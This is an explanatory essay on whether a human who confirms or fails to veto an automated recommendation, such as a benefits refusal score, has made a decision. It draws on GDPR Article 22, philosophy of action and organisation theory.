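# What counts as a decision when a person can override an automated recommendation

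## What the question is and why the word "decision" matters

Many organisations use software to work out a result for an individual case, such as a credit application or an insurance claim, and then show that result to a member of staff who can change it. Staff often leave it unchanged. Lawyers and philosophers have both tried to work out whether the software's result was then already a decision, whether the person who left it unchanged decided anything, and how anyone could prove either.

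Suppose a benefits officer opens a claim that a system has already compared with earlier claims. The screen shows "refuse, risk 87 of 100" beside two buttons, Confirm and Change. A higher number means a closer match to claims that turned out to be unfounded. The officer presses Confirm after five seconds, and a refusal letter goes out.

An automated output is anything a system produces about a case, whether a score, a rank, a flag or a finished result. A recommendation is an output that proposes an outcome which a person may accept or change. "Refuse" is therefore a recommendation, but a score of 87 alone is not, though an officer might well treat it as one. Override power is the officer's formal authority to replace the proposed outcome, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. A preparatory act supplies material for a later decision but does not itself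 count as the decision. Rubber-stamping means approving a proposed outcome without considering whether it is right. Approval within five seconds suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't establish it, since the officer may have read the whole file the day before.

The two buttons are an example of mandatory sign-off, in which nothing takes effect until a person approves it. The office could instead have bought a system with a veto window, in which a refusal goes out at midnight unless an officer stops it. If an officer is away from the desk all day, the refusals wait under mandatory sign-off but still go out under a veto window.

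"Did the officer decide to refuse the claim?" sounds like one question, but it runs three together:

- Has a decision been made at all?
- If so, who made it? The officer is one candidate. Others are the manager who chose the score at which the word "refuse" appears, the authority as a body and, if software can decide things, the system.
- Did anyone make it consciously, in the sense of thinking about this claim and concluding that it should fail?

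The answers can differ. A refusal might count in law as a decision, and as the officer's decision because the officer had the authority and pressed the button, even though nobody thought about the claimant.

### What turns on the answers

In many legal systems, a claimant can appeal or ask a court for review only once there is a decision to challenge. If the officer's click does not count as a decision, the claimant may first have to press the authority to make one. If the click is the decision and the recommendation was a preparatory act, the claimant challenges the refusal and cites faults in the score as part of that challenge. If the recommendation was itself the decision, the claimant challenges the score, and what the officer did afterwards matters much less.

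Whether there was a decision also affects how easily the authority can change course. Suppose the screen had read "grant", the officer had confirmed it just as fast, and a week later the office wanted to withdraw the letter as a mistake. An authority that has made a decision can often undo it only by the route the law lays down, while one that has merely sent a letter by accident has more freedom to withdraw it. The claimant would then insist that the five-second confirmation was a decision, and the office would like to say nobody made one. On the mental-process test, there is no decision unless someone reached a conclusion by thinking about the matter. On the outward-act test, an authorised act that looks like a decision is one, whatever its author thought. The Australian case of Pintarich, about a computer-generated letter from the tax office, depended on that difference. Neither test favours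 claimants as such. A strict reading of the mental-process test might free a refused claimant from the refusal, but it might also take the grant away from a successful one.

Which safeguards apply depends on who decided. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those taken with no human involvement or too little to count. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, an organisation making such a decision needs the person's explicit consent, a contract for which the decision is necessary, or a law that authorises it. If the organisation relies on consent or contract, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the outcome. The organisation must also give meaningful information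 about the logic involved. A benefits authority would normally rely on a law, which under the GDPR should contain its own suitable safeguards.

If the officer made the decision, none of these special rules applies, though the claimant still has the rest of data protection law and any appeal the benefits legislation offers. An authority therefore has a reason unrelated to accuracy for involving an officer, and a claimant has a reason to ask what the officer actually did.

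The word "decision" also affects who must answer for a wrong refusal. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people may follow a computer's advice partly to reduce their own responsibility. If the law treats the officer as the one who decided, the officer is responsible, even if they thought the system was. If the law treats the officer as a bystander, it must look to the manager who set the threshold or the authority that bought the system, and habitually pressing Confirm becomes a fairly effective way for the officer to avoid responsibility.

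### The wording of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing ...". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Zuiderveen Borgesius, adapting an analysis by the legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, divides the provision into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based on automated data processing, it must be based solely on that processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

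Two of these are easy to establish in the officer's case. Software produced the score from data about the claimant, so there was automated processing. The refusal has a legal effect because it settles whether the claimant has a right to the money. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a decision on a social benefit granted by law as an example of a legal effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, takes the same view of the UK's version of the Regulation. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists the refusal of a benefit alongside visas, permits and fines. The "similarly significant" limb covers cases like an automatic refusal of credit, which doesn't change a person's legal rights but can still do serious harm.

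That leaves "decision" and "solely", and the three questions about the officer bear on exactly those two words.

In *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the provision that Article 22 replaced, Bygrave (2000) found no explanation of the word "decision" in the legislation or in the papers that led up to it. Bygrave argued that deciding about a person ordinarily means taking an attitude or stance towards them. Plans, suggestions and advice can come close to being decisions, and an organisation cannot escape the rule just by calling its output advice. On this account, a decision must have some binding effect on its maker, enough that the maker is likely to act on it. Whether a recommendation in the benefits office counts as a decision therefore depends partly on practice, because a recommendation that officers reject a third of the time binds the authority much less than one they confirm every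 time.

Bygrave also considered two replies to the objection that software cannot decide because a decision is a mental action. The first is that a program's logical steps are close enough to those of a mind for the purposes of the rule. The second is that a human does make the decision, namely the person responsible for the programming. If the second reply is right, the person who makes a decision may never have heard of the claimant.

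The law still did not define "decision" when the ICO wrote its guidance a quarter of a century later. The ICO reads the word broadly, as a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. "Refuse, risk 87 of 100" seems to fit that description before the officer has even looked at it. The guidance makes an exception for systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, such as a payment terminal that rejects a type of card the shop does not take. In such cases, the ICO says, the human made the decision. A program that rejects every claimant below the statutory age would presumably fall under the exception, and a risk score built from a claimant's history would not. In the EU, the Court of Justice had already held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be the decision in some circumstances.

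Bygrave proposed a relative meaning for "solely", under which a decision is solely automated when no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if the paperwork attributes it to someone. If "solely" meant that no human had any part in the process, the rule would never apply, because people write the programs. UK legislation now has a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Meaningful human involvement is participation substantial enough to take the decision out of that category. The ICO does not count designing or building the system, since that happens long before anyone's case comes up, so Bygrave's programmer could be the author of a decision without being meaningfully involved in it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan on a system's recommendation.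 Article 22 does not apply to that denial as long as the employee is not rubber-stamping the recommendation, and the benefits case depends on the same condition.

It is also unclear what kind of right this is. A "right not to be subject to" something could be a power that a person must invoke, or a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains. Bygrave thought the older provision let each country choose. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that Article 22 is generally assumed to ban such decisions in principle, subject to the exceptions. The difference matters in practice because claimants may not know that a system scored them. The UK has moved away from a general ban. As the ICO explains it, UK law now permits significant solely automated decisions subject to safeguards, and keeps tighter conditions for those that use sensitive data. Those conditions would apply to a disability benefit claim,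 which relies on health data.

### Where the rule came from

The rule began in France with the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of what became the data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involves assessing human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private decisions of the same kind could not be based *only* on such a profile, so a benefits officer could use one if something else also went into the decision. The word "only" creates the difficulty about the officer who presses Confirm. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

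Few countries copied the French rule until the EU took it up. The European Commission came to fear that differing national laws would obstruct trade within the internal market, and in 1990 it proposed a common directive (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*). Article 15 of the version adopted in 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of them, such as creditworthiness or conduct.

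In 1990, as Bygrave recounts, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, which they cannot do when an institution judges them on their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it also worried that human decision-makers might abdicate responsibility by giving too much weight to results from sophisticated software, because those results look objective. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, quotes the Commission's 1992 conclusion that data processing could help someone decide but could not settle the result, because "human judgment must have its place".

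The Commission's 1992 worry fits the benefits officer almost perfectly, because it was about a person who is present, has the power to disagree and defers anyway. The wording of the rule fits less well, because "solely" most obviously describes a process with no person in it. Bygrave's relative reading is one way to reconcile the wording with the worry, by treating a person who assesses nothing as absent. A more literal reader could answer that legislators who wanted to regulate excessive deference could have said so instead of writing "solely".

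Courts rarely had to choose between these readings because hardly anyone used Article 15, which Zuiderveen Borgesius called a dead letter in a 2018 study. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018, replaced Article 15 with Article 22. The new article dropped the requirement that the processing be intended to evaluate personal aspects, allowed explicit consent as an exception, and spelled out the right to human intervention. Hoofnagle and colleagues see a clear preference in the Regulation as a whole for keeping a human in the loop. The Regulation did not add a definition of "decision".

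The Regulation is under revision. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection and other digital rules. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the package, which would amend the GDPR, was going into negotiations between the EU institutions. The 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force until those negotiations produce a new law.

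## What it is to decide

With no legal definition of "decision" to go by, Bygrave fell back on what people ordinarily mean by the word. Philosophers and organisation theorists have tried to spell that meaning out, and their accounts give different verdicts on the benefits officer. Imagine three officers who all see "refuse, risk 87 of 100" and all press Confirm:

- The careful officer reads the file, concludes that the claimant fails one of the conditions for the benefit, and presses Confirm.
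- The quick officer wonders whether to open the file, thinks that 87 is high enough, and presses Confirm after five seconds without opening it.
- The habitual officer has confirmed ninety claims that morning. The screen comes up and the officer presses Confirm, also after five seconds, while thinking about lunch.

A log of clicks and times would look the same for the quick officer and the habitual one.

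### Forming an intention

In *Free Will and Neuroscience*, Alfred Mele (2013) defines deciding to do something as performing a very brief action of forming an intention to do it. Many philosophers of action hold some version of this view, which Mele has worked out in detail. Deliberation may take hours, but it is a separate activity that sometimes comes before the decision. Mele also believes that uncertainty about what to do helps prompt every decision. Without that uncertainty, a person may still acquire an intention but does not decide. For example, someone who gets home and takes out a key intends to unlock the door, but normally had nothing to decide.

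The careful officer opened the file without knowing whether to refuse and ended up intending to refuse, so that was a decision. The quick officer was briefly unsure whether to look further and settled it by forming an intention to press Confirm. That was also a decision, and its speed doesn't disqualify it, because every decision is quick on Mele's account. The habitual officer probably intended to press the button, since pressing it was no accident, but made no decision because there was no uncertainty to settle.

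Whether the officer made a decision therefore depends on whether the officer had an open question in mind before the click. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, points out that people rarely intend in advance to decide on a particular option, because anyone who had got that far could simply intend to take it. They usually intend to decide *what* to do. Mele (2021), in *Deciding*, argues accordingly that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it, as in ordinary decisions. The careful officer intentionally decided to refuse, but had intended beforehand only to decide whether to refuse.

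Psychological work on habit supports the verdict on the habitual officer. According to *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005), repetition builds associations in memory between an action and stable features of its setting, and people store these associations separately from their intentions. The setting alone can then trigger the action, as when someone walks into a dark room and reaches for the light switch without deciding to. A Confirm button that appears in the same corner of the screen ninety times a morning is a very stable feature of the officer's setting, and could trigger a click in the same way.

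Still, acting out of habit doesn't settle whether someone has made a decision. Douskos, in *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts*, argues that habits need not be automatic and that a habitual act can involve deliberation. An officer might habitually confirm scores above 80 and still pause to consider each one.

Whether a decision was conscious is a separate question. Mele calls a decision consciously made if the person is conscious of making it at the time. Some neuroscientists think they have detected decisions that people make before they are aware of them. In a 2008 experiment that Mele discusses, Soon and colleagues asked participants to choose either a left or a right button and press it immediately. The researchers could predict the choice from brain scans several seconds ahead, with about 60% accuracy. Mele thinks they more likely detected a slight unconscious bias towards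 one button than a decision to press it. Mele also argues that such results can't be extended to decisions in general, because the participants had no reason to prefer either button.

The benefits officer has reasons to prefer one button, and most of them are in the file. The officer who acted quickly is harder to classify, because that officer could have seen the reasons with one click but didn't look.

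### Deciding to confirm and deciding the case

On Mele's definition, a person always decides to do something in particular. So what did the quick officer decide to do?

Lecture notes on choice from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a common four-stage philosophical picture. A person deliberates, decides *that* some action is best, decides *to* do it, and acts. Deciding that an action is best produces a belief, while deciding to do it produces an intention. The careful officer went through all four stages. The quick officer decided to press Confirm without working out whether the claimant was ineligible.

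Deciding the case means settling whether this claimant is entitled to the benefit and acting on the answer. Deciding to confirm means settling whether to let the proposed outcome take effect. An officer can do both at once, as the careful officer did, or neither, as the habitual officer did. An officer can also decide to confirm without deciding the case.

One way to tell the careful officer from the quick one is to ask what each would have done if the same claim had been marked "grant, risk 12". The careful officer, having found that the claimant failed a condition, would have pressed Change. The quick officer would presumably have confirmed the grant. The test is imperfect, because a careful officer who sees "grant" may read the file less suspiciously and miss the problem. But if an officer would have confirmed either recommendation, it is hard to see what the officer settled about the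 claimant.

The quick officer could object that everyone in the office knows what the button does, so deciding to press it amounts to deciding to refuse. The officer probably did decide to refuse the claim. People don't intend every effect they foresee (a driver knows that the trip will wear down the tyres), but a refusal is hardly a side effect of pressing Confirm on a screen that reads "refuse". But it doesn't follow that the officer decided that the claimant was ineligible.

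The officer might also say, "I did think the claimant was ineligible, because the system is usually right." Officials often rely on other people's findings, and few would deny that an officer who accepts a doctor's report on a claimant's back injury still decides the claim. But the doctor answers only a medical question, and the officer still has to work out whether someone with that injury meets the legal condition. The system's recommendation to refuse covers the whole question of eligibility. An officer who accepts it on trust may sincerely believe that the claimant is ineligible, but someone or something else did all the work of reaching that conclusion.

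The quick officer reached a conclusion about whether to confirm the recommendation, so a court applying the mental-process test would have to say which conclusion the test requires.

### Closing the question

In *Reasons for Action, Decisions and Norms*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1975) says that someone decides when they reach a conclusion about what to do and treat the time for deliberating as over. The decision then gives them two kinds of reason. Someone who has decided to take the 8.15 train has an ordinary, first-order reason to be at the station by then. They also have a reason to stop comparing timetables and to disregard the small advantages of the 8.40. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It has limits, and news of a strike would reopen the question.

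Anyone who has decided treats the decision as a reason, but whether it really is one depends on whether the decision was valid. For example, a foolish decision to refuse a claim shouldn't create a good reason to refuse it.

The careful officer fits Raz's account well, because that officer weighed the evidence, reached a conclusion and moved on. The quick officer hardly deliberated about the claimant, so had little deliberation to end, but did settle whether to open the file. On this account too, the quick officer decided to confirm without deciding the case. The habitual officer had no open question to close.

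Raz's account also suggests looking at what happens after the click. Suppose a letter from the claimant arrives that afternoon. An officer who has decided the case will ask whether the letter justifies reopening it, and will probably remember what made the case difficult. An officer who never considered the claim has no decision to reopen and will be reading about the claimant for the first time.

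An officer can also settle a question in advance. Suppose the quick officer resolved last month to accept every score above 80, after checking a sample of them and finding no mistakes. That was a real decision, made after deliberation, and it is why the officer didn't open today's file. But it was a decision about a class of claims, and the officer made it without having heard of this claimant, much like the programmer in Bygrave's argument. If a manager made the same policy a binding rule, then on Raz's theory the rule itself is an exclusionary reason, and the officer who follows it sets the merits aside because someone with authority has said to.

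Not everyone accepts that exclusionary reasons exist. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that they are never needed in deliberation. Himma is writing about Raz's view of mandatory rules, but a similar doubt arises about decisions. The careful officer stops reading because there are forty more claims to get through and another hour with this file is unlikely to change anything. These ordinary reasons seem enough to explain why the officer stops. If so, Raz was wrong about why a decision closes a question, but deciding would still close it, and the verdicts on the three officers depend only on that.

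### Choosing without a verdict

The four-stage picture has people judge what is best and then decide to do it. Richard Holton thinks they often decide without having made the judgement. Holton (2006), in *The Act of Choice*, builds an account of choice on three features:

1. Choice is an action.
2. A person's prior beliefs and desires do not determine it.
3. A person who faces the question of what to do typically won't act without choosing, and choosing is typically enough to get them to act.

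Holton argues that none of this requires a will that escapes causation. People need to choose because they often can't work out which option is best. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a person may be indifferent between the options or think them impossible to compare, but most often lacks the time or resources to find out which is better.

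An officer with a long queue of claims fits that description closely. This quick officer had a question in mind and chose without time to judge the answer. Holton's account counts that choice as a decision because, unlike Raz's, it doesn't require a conclusion about what ought to be done. Neither account counts the habitual officer as deciding, because the question never arose for that officer.

Holton also distinguishes choosing from random picking. When people choose, they often use abilities that help them choose well, even if they couldn't say what is best. An experienced officer might glance at the summary, feel that nothing is out of place, and confirm. If that feeling is sensitive to the kinds of claim that tend to go wrong, the officer is using an ability. An officer who would have confirmed anything isn't picking at random either, since the result is always the same, but isn't using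 any ability to tell good refusals from bad ones.

On this view, a judgement about what is best will often come after the choice. The quick officer may press Confirm, glance back at the score and only then come to believe that the claimant was ineligible. The officer would sincerely report that belief if asked, which is one reason to be careful with people's later accounts of how they decided.

### Snap decisions and expert decisions

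One could argue that the quick officer decided nothing, because deciding requires deliberation and nobody can deliberate about a benefit claim in five seconds.

The faulty premise is that deciding requires deliberation. Shepherd describes the end of game four of the 1987 NBA Finals, when Magic Johnson of the Los Angeles Lakers had an open shot. He was a bit far from the basket, and there was too much time left, six seconds. He decided not to shoot, moved closer, and took a hook shot four seconds later. If deciding required anything like the careful officer's half-hour with the file, Johnson would not have made a decision, which is hard to believe.

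A defender of the premise could say that Johnson did deliberate, only very fast. That may well be true, but then five seconds can be long enough for an officer to deliberate too, and speed alone no longer shows that the officer didn't.

Or the defender could say that Johnson did not decide but acted automatically, as he had been trained to. Some philosophers think of deciding as something that happens to a person. Shepherd quotes Galen Strawson's description of most decisions as "distinctively rational reflex", and Wayne Wu's suggestion that deciding is the automatic end of a longer activity that the person controls. These views apply to slow decisions as much as fast ones, including Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs, which Shepherd discusses alongside Johnson's. They therefore give no reason to treat the quick officer differently from the careful one.

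The passive view responds to a real difficulty. When people do something intentionally, they usually have an aim that guides them, as Johnson did once he had decided on a hook shot. A person who intends only to decide what to do has no such guide, because that intention leaves open what to do. So how could anyone control what they decide at the moment of deciding? Shepherd's answer relies on the person's skill in deliberating and the role of attention in deciding.

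Attention seems to be a better guide than time to whether someone has decided a case. In those six seconds Johnson was attending to the distance and the clock, the things his decision ought to have depended on. An experienced officer might decide a case in five seconds by looking at the claimant's date of birth and the date of the claim, seeing that they rule the claim out, and pressing Confirm. The quick officer also took five seconds but spent them on the score, and so decided only to press Confirm.

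The comparison with sport is limited. Johnson had taken thousands of shots and could see within moments whether each one went in. A benefits officer may never find out that a refusal was wrong, particularly if the claimant doesn't appeal. Ten years of confirming recommendations might make an officer fast but not good at spotting mistakes, so an officer who claims an expert's eye needs some evidence for it.

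Of the three accounts, Raz's fits snap decisions worst, because he holds that a decision ends deliberation, which means some deliberation must come first. He could treat snap decisions as marginal cases of deciding. Mele's condition, that the person was uncertain what to do, looks more promising than requiring deliberation. Johnson and the quick officer meet it, but the habitual officer does not.

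### Decisions that many people put together

The discussion so far has treated the decision as something that happens inside the officer's head. Herbert Simon thought this was a poor way to understand organisations. In the fourth edition of *Administrative Behavior* (1997; first edition 1947), he wrote, "Decision-making in organizations does not go on in isolated human heads."

Simon uses "decision" for any process, conscious or not, that narrows the many things a person could physically do at a given moment to the one they do. This includes the reflex by which a typist hits the right key. All three officers decided in this sense, the habitual officer in much the same way as the typist.

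Simon's definition of a decision covers typing reflexes, so it can't separate rubber-stamping from judgement. He was interested in where the material for a decision comes from, not in that distinction. He calls the facts and values that enter into a decision *decision premises*, and compares the decision to a manufactured product whose parts come from different departments.

The refusal rests on many premises. The legislature set the conditions for the benefit. The system's designers chose which features of past claims to compare, and a manager chose the score at which "refuse" appears. The careful officer added facts from the file and a judgement about what they meant. The quick officer added a willingness to accept the score, and the habitual officer added nothing about the claim.

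The manager's contribution, setting the threshold, is easy to overlook because it looks technical. A low threshold leads to more wrong refusals, and a high one to more wrong payments. Simon describes a recreation administrator who never consciously weighs the department's aims against one another. If the programme emphasises athletics for adolescent boys, the administrator has still given that aim a weight in practice. Similarly, a manager who picks 80 because it is a round number has still set how much one kind of mistake counts against the other for every claimant.

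Simon's definition of authority describes the quick officer better than anything in the philosophers' accounts. A subordinate accepts authority when they let a superior's decision guide them without independently examining its merits. Simon adds that authority can also run upwards and sideways. An executive who asks a secretary to decide about file cabinets, and then accepts the recommendation without re-examining it, is accepting the secretary's authority. On the organisation chart, the benefits officer can override the system, but when the quick officer presses Confirm, authority in Simon's sense lies with the system, or with the people who built it and set its threshold. Simon would not have objected to naming the system itself. In the 1997 commentary he says computers can make decisions, and lists evaluating credit risks among the areas where they play an important role or sometimes do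 the whole task.

Simon thought an organisation could still hold its staff accountable when many people contribute to a decision. He gives accountability as one reason for dividing decisions between levels of the organisation. But anyone using his method in an inquiry would want to know what each person contributed, and might find that the officer who pressed the button contributed very little.

### Decisions as communications

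Simon's decision still involves people choosing, even if there are many of them. *The Communicative Constitution of the World* (Grothe-Hammer, 2022) explains that for the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, a decision is a kind of communication, not a mental event. Communication requires that someone utters something, that the utterance carries information, and that someone else understands that it does, even if they misunderstand the information. A communication is a decision if it also conveys, openly or by implication, that there were alternatives. "I am going to employ candidate A and not candidate B" conveys a choice, whereas "I love you" conveys only itself. If a course of action appears to have no alternative, there is no decision.

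These conditions do not include the officer's state of mind. A refusal letter meets all of them if the claimant reads it and understands it as a refusal, since everyone knows that the authority could have granted the claim. This is true whether the careful, the quick or the habitual officer pressed the button.

Luhmann's account can lead to the opposite conclusion from mental accounts such as Mele's. If the careful officer reads the file, resolves to refuse and presses Confirm, but a fault wipes the click before anyone else learns of it, Mele would say the officer has decided. Luhmann would say that nothing has yet happened that the organisation could treat as a decision. If the habitual officer's refusal reaches the claimant, Luhmann would count it as a decision, but Mele would not say that the officer had decided.

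Organisations can also turn behaviour into decisions afterwards. Grothe-Hammer quotes Luhmann's remark that practically all behaviour in an organisation, "even machine operation, dealing with enquiries, or coming late to work", can be treated as a decision once someone makes an issue of it. Colleagues may even treat ignoring a decision as a decision, whether or not the person meant it as one. So if the claimant complains and a supervisor asks the habitual officer "Why did you refuse this?", the organisation then treats the click as the officer's decision, and the officer will have to defend or reverse it.

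Wilz's *Got any ideas* offers a less radical version that still gives people a role. It uses a crisis in civil aviation to show a decision emerging from communication, and becoming real as people perceive it and call it a decision. There is much less communication in a benefits office, where the system makes one recommendation, the officer responds with one click, and the claimant usually hears nothing until the process is over.

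Luhmann's account explains how an authority can have decided a claim that no individual thought about, which is hard to explain on the mental accounts. It helps much less with whether the authority was right to put the officer's name on the result. An organisation can attribute a refusal to an officer who barely looked at it, and the officer may have had little say in that. The theory does suggest checking whether managers have made it clear that officers must always press Confirm. If they have, Change appears on the screen but is not a real alternative. The claimant still receives a decision, because the authority could have granted the claim, but the officer's click no longer conveys a choice to anyone in the office who knows about the instruction.

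## Approving, vetoing and failing to intervene

All three benefits officers had to press Confirm before a refusal could go out. Under a veto window, a refusal goes out at midnight unless a supervisor presses Stop, and on most nights the supervisor doesn't. The question is whether a refusal counts as the supervisor's decision when the supervisor could have stopped it but didn't.

People often describe both arrangements as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields that give the human different roles. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises serious actions, and in machine learning the human's responses can help train the model. An officer who presses Confirm authorises a refusal, while a supervisor with a veto is meant to prevent harm.

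### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these roles by what would happen if the person did nothing:

- A person is *in* the loop if no run of the process can effectively produce an output without that person's contribution.
- A person is *on* the loop if the process effectively produces an output by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override it.

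The default is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, so the officer with the Confirm button is a gate and the supervisor with the Stop button is a switch. "Output" covers scores and recommendations as well as final results, and Baum and Laux leave open whether any of these is legally a decision.

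The classification depends on where the process begins and ends. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic, so the driver is a gate for the first process and a switch for the second. In the benefits office, the system recommends refusal without any help from the officer, who is a gate only for the refusal itself. The authority can truthfully say that it never refuses a claim without a person's approval, and the claimant can reply that the system could recommend refusal without anyone doing anything.

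It also matters when a person can intervene. The supervisor can stop this refusal until midnight. An auditor who reads last month's refusals can only change how the system treats later claims. The manager who set the threshold at 80, and reviews it every quarter, limits in advance what the system may do. Baum and Laux count all three as on the loop, but only the supervisor can, by intervening, become causally necessary for the result of an individual claim.

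### Levels 5 and 6

Engineers have long placed approval and veto next to each other on a scale of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. From least to most automated, the levels are:

1. The system offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
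5. It carries out an action if the user approves.
6. It gives the user a limited time to veto an action, then carries it out.
7. It acts and then informs the user.
8. It acts and informs the user only on request.
9. It acts and informs the user only if the system determines that this is necessary.
10. It acts without human intervention.

Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more small increase in automation. A person who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

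For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises against automating beyond level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option. Taken literally, that would rule out even the Confirm button, because the officer would have to issue the refusal rather than approve one that was ready to send. But the FAA was writing about aviation, and a benefits office may think a refusal less risky than the claimant does.

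An office could move from level 5 to level 6 by changing one setting. Suppose a supervisor has a hundred refusals to check, reads sixty of the files and objects to two. The supervisor does the same amount of thinking at either level, but the logs differ. At level 5 the supervisor must also click to approve the forty unread files, and the log shows 98 approvals. At level 6 the log shows only two vetoes.

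Baum and Laux discuss the person who watches and deliberately does nothing. If the output can't take effect without that person's endorsement, the arrangement is mandatory sign-off and the person is a gate, however routine the endorsement has become. If the output would take effect anyway, watching without intervening makes no causal difference to it. They think the watching still has a point, because the watcher certifies the output and would have stopped a defective one.

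Whether the supervisor's inaction made a causal difference depends on the comparison. The refusal would still have gone out at midnight if no supervisor had been there, but pressing Stop would have prevented it. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes, and Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, develops an account of responsibility for omissions that doesn't depend on the answer.

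Either way, causal necessity can't be what makes someone a decision-maker. On Baum and Laux's account, a supervisor becomes necessary for the result by pressing Stop, but not by letting a refusal through. If deciding required causal necessity, a supervisor who read a hundred files with equal care and stopped two refusals would have decided only two claims. It seems much more natural to say they decided all hundred.

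### Necessary people who decide nothing

A person can also be necessary to an outcome without deciding it. Suppose a refusal takes effect only when the claimant receives it on paper. A clerk presses a key to print the day's letters, and a courier delivers them. If the process runs from the claim to the moment the refusal takes effect, the clerk and the courier are both gates, but neither has decided anything about the claimant.

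The causal test can't explain why the officer decides and the courier doesn't if the process is redrawn to end when the officer presses Confirm. That endpoint excludes the clerk and the courier, but the reason for choosing it is that the officer is supposed to be the one deciding.

The taxonomy allows for this, since Baum and Laux never claim that every gate involves a decision. They say that a person who must click "approve" on every case but does so without real judgement is in the loop yet provides no meaningful oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of oversight work that adopts the taxonomy, likewise concludes that a gate people pass routinely supplies no oversight at all. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A supervisor with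 a veto could meet that standard even where an officer who has a Confirm button doesn't.

Overseeing claims is different from deciding them, however. A good overseer might look at one claim in twenty and decide only those. The causal test needs additions to explain why the careful officer decides a claim and the courier doesn't. The obvious candidates are authority, attention, understanding and readiness to act differently.

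Being able to block an outcome is different from having the authority to override a decision. Suppose the courier opens the envelope, reads the file, agrees that the claim should fail and delivers the letter. The courier has paid attention and may have understood everything, but never had the authority to decide the claim. The courier could also throw the letter in a river, which would stop the refusal from taking effect but would not replace the officer's decision with another.

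The quick officer had all the authority the job provides but looked only at the score. The officer therefore decided to confirm the recommendation but did not decide the case itself.

**Understanding.** An officer who doesn't know which facts would entitle a claimant to the benefit can't settle whether the claimant qualifies, even after reading every page of the file. The officer doesn't need to know how the system calculates its score, unless the score is the only reason for refusing.

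A person's understanding may itself depend on the system. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score alongside independent legal reasoning with a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger an early-warning system has gradually shaped. The clinician can still override the system, but partly thinks in its terms. A benefits officer with ten years' experience of the scores might come to see certain files as suspicious because the system always flagged them. It would be odd to deny that this officer decides claims, since people learn how to judge from all sorts of sources. But because the officer learned partly from the system, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

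Readiness to act differently is harder to assess, because a person who agrees with a recommendation never has to show it.

### Four supervisors at midnight

Suppose four supervisors are each responsible for the same refusal on different nights. Each has a Stop button, none presses it, and the refusal goes out at midnight.

**The sleeping supervisor** dozes off at eight without opening the file. This supervisor didn't decide the claim, but the office might say that silence counts as agreement. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains when it does. A chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. The members who stay silent have consented, provided that:

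- they are awake and know that the chairman is asking for their consent
- they have a reasonable time to object and know how to do so
- they know when that time ends
- objecting is reasonably easy
- objecting wouldn't have extremely bad consequences for them

The sleeping supervisor fails the first condition, even if they would have let the refusal through anyway. Simmons distinguishes consenting from merely being disposed to consent if asked, and there is a similar difference between deciding a claim and being likely to have decided it a certain way.

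Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, thinks Simmons is too strict. Edward imagines a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. It wouldn't be strange for a colleague to say later, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward thinks the member's silence can count as consent because the member is responsible for not paying attention. Members could also agree when they join the board that silence will count as consent, whatever they intend.

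Edward may be right about consent, which is largely a matter of what people owe each other afterwards. An authority could similarly make supervisors responsible for every refusal they don't stop. That would give supervisors a good reason to stay awake, but it wouldn't mean that the sleeping supervisor had decided this claimant's case. Clarke allows that people can be responsible for things they forget to do, perhaps because of something they did earlier. The sleeping supervisor can likewise be to blame for the refusal without having decided on it.

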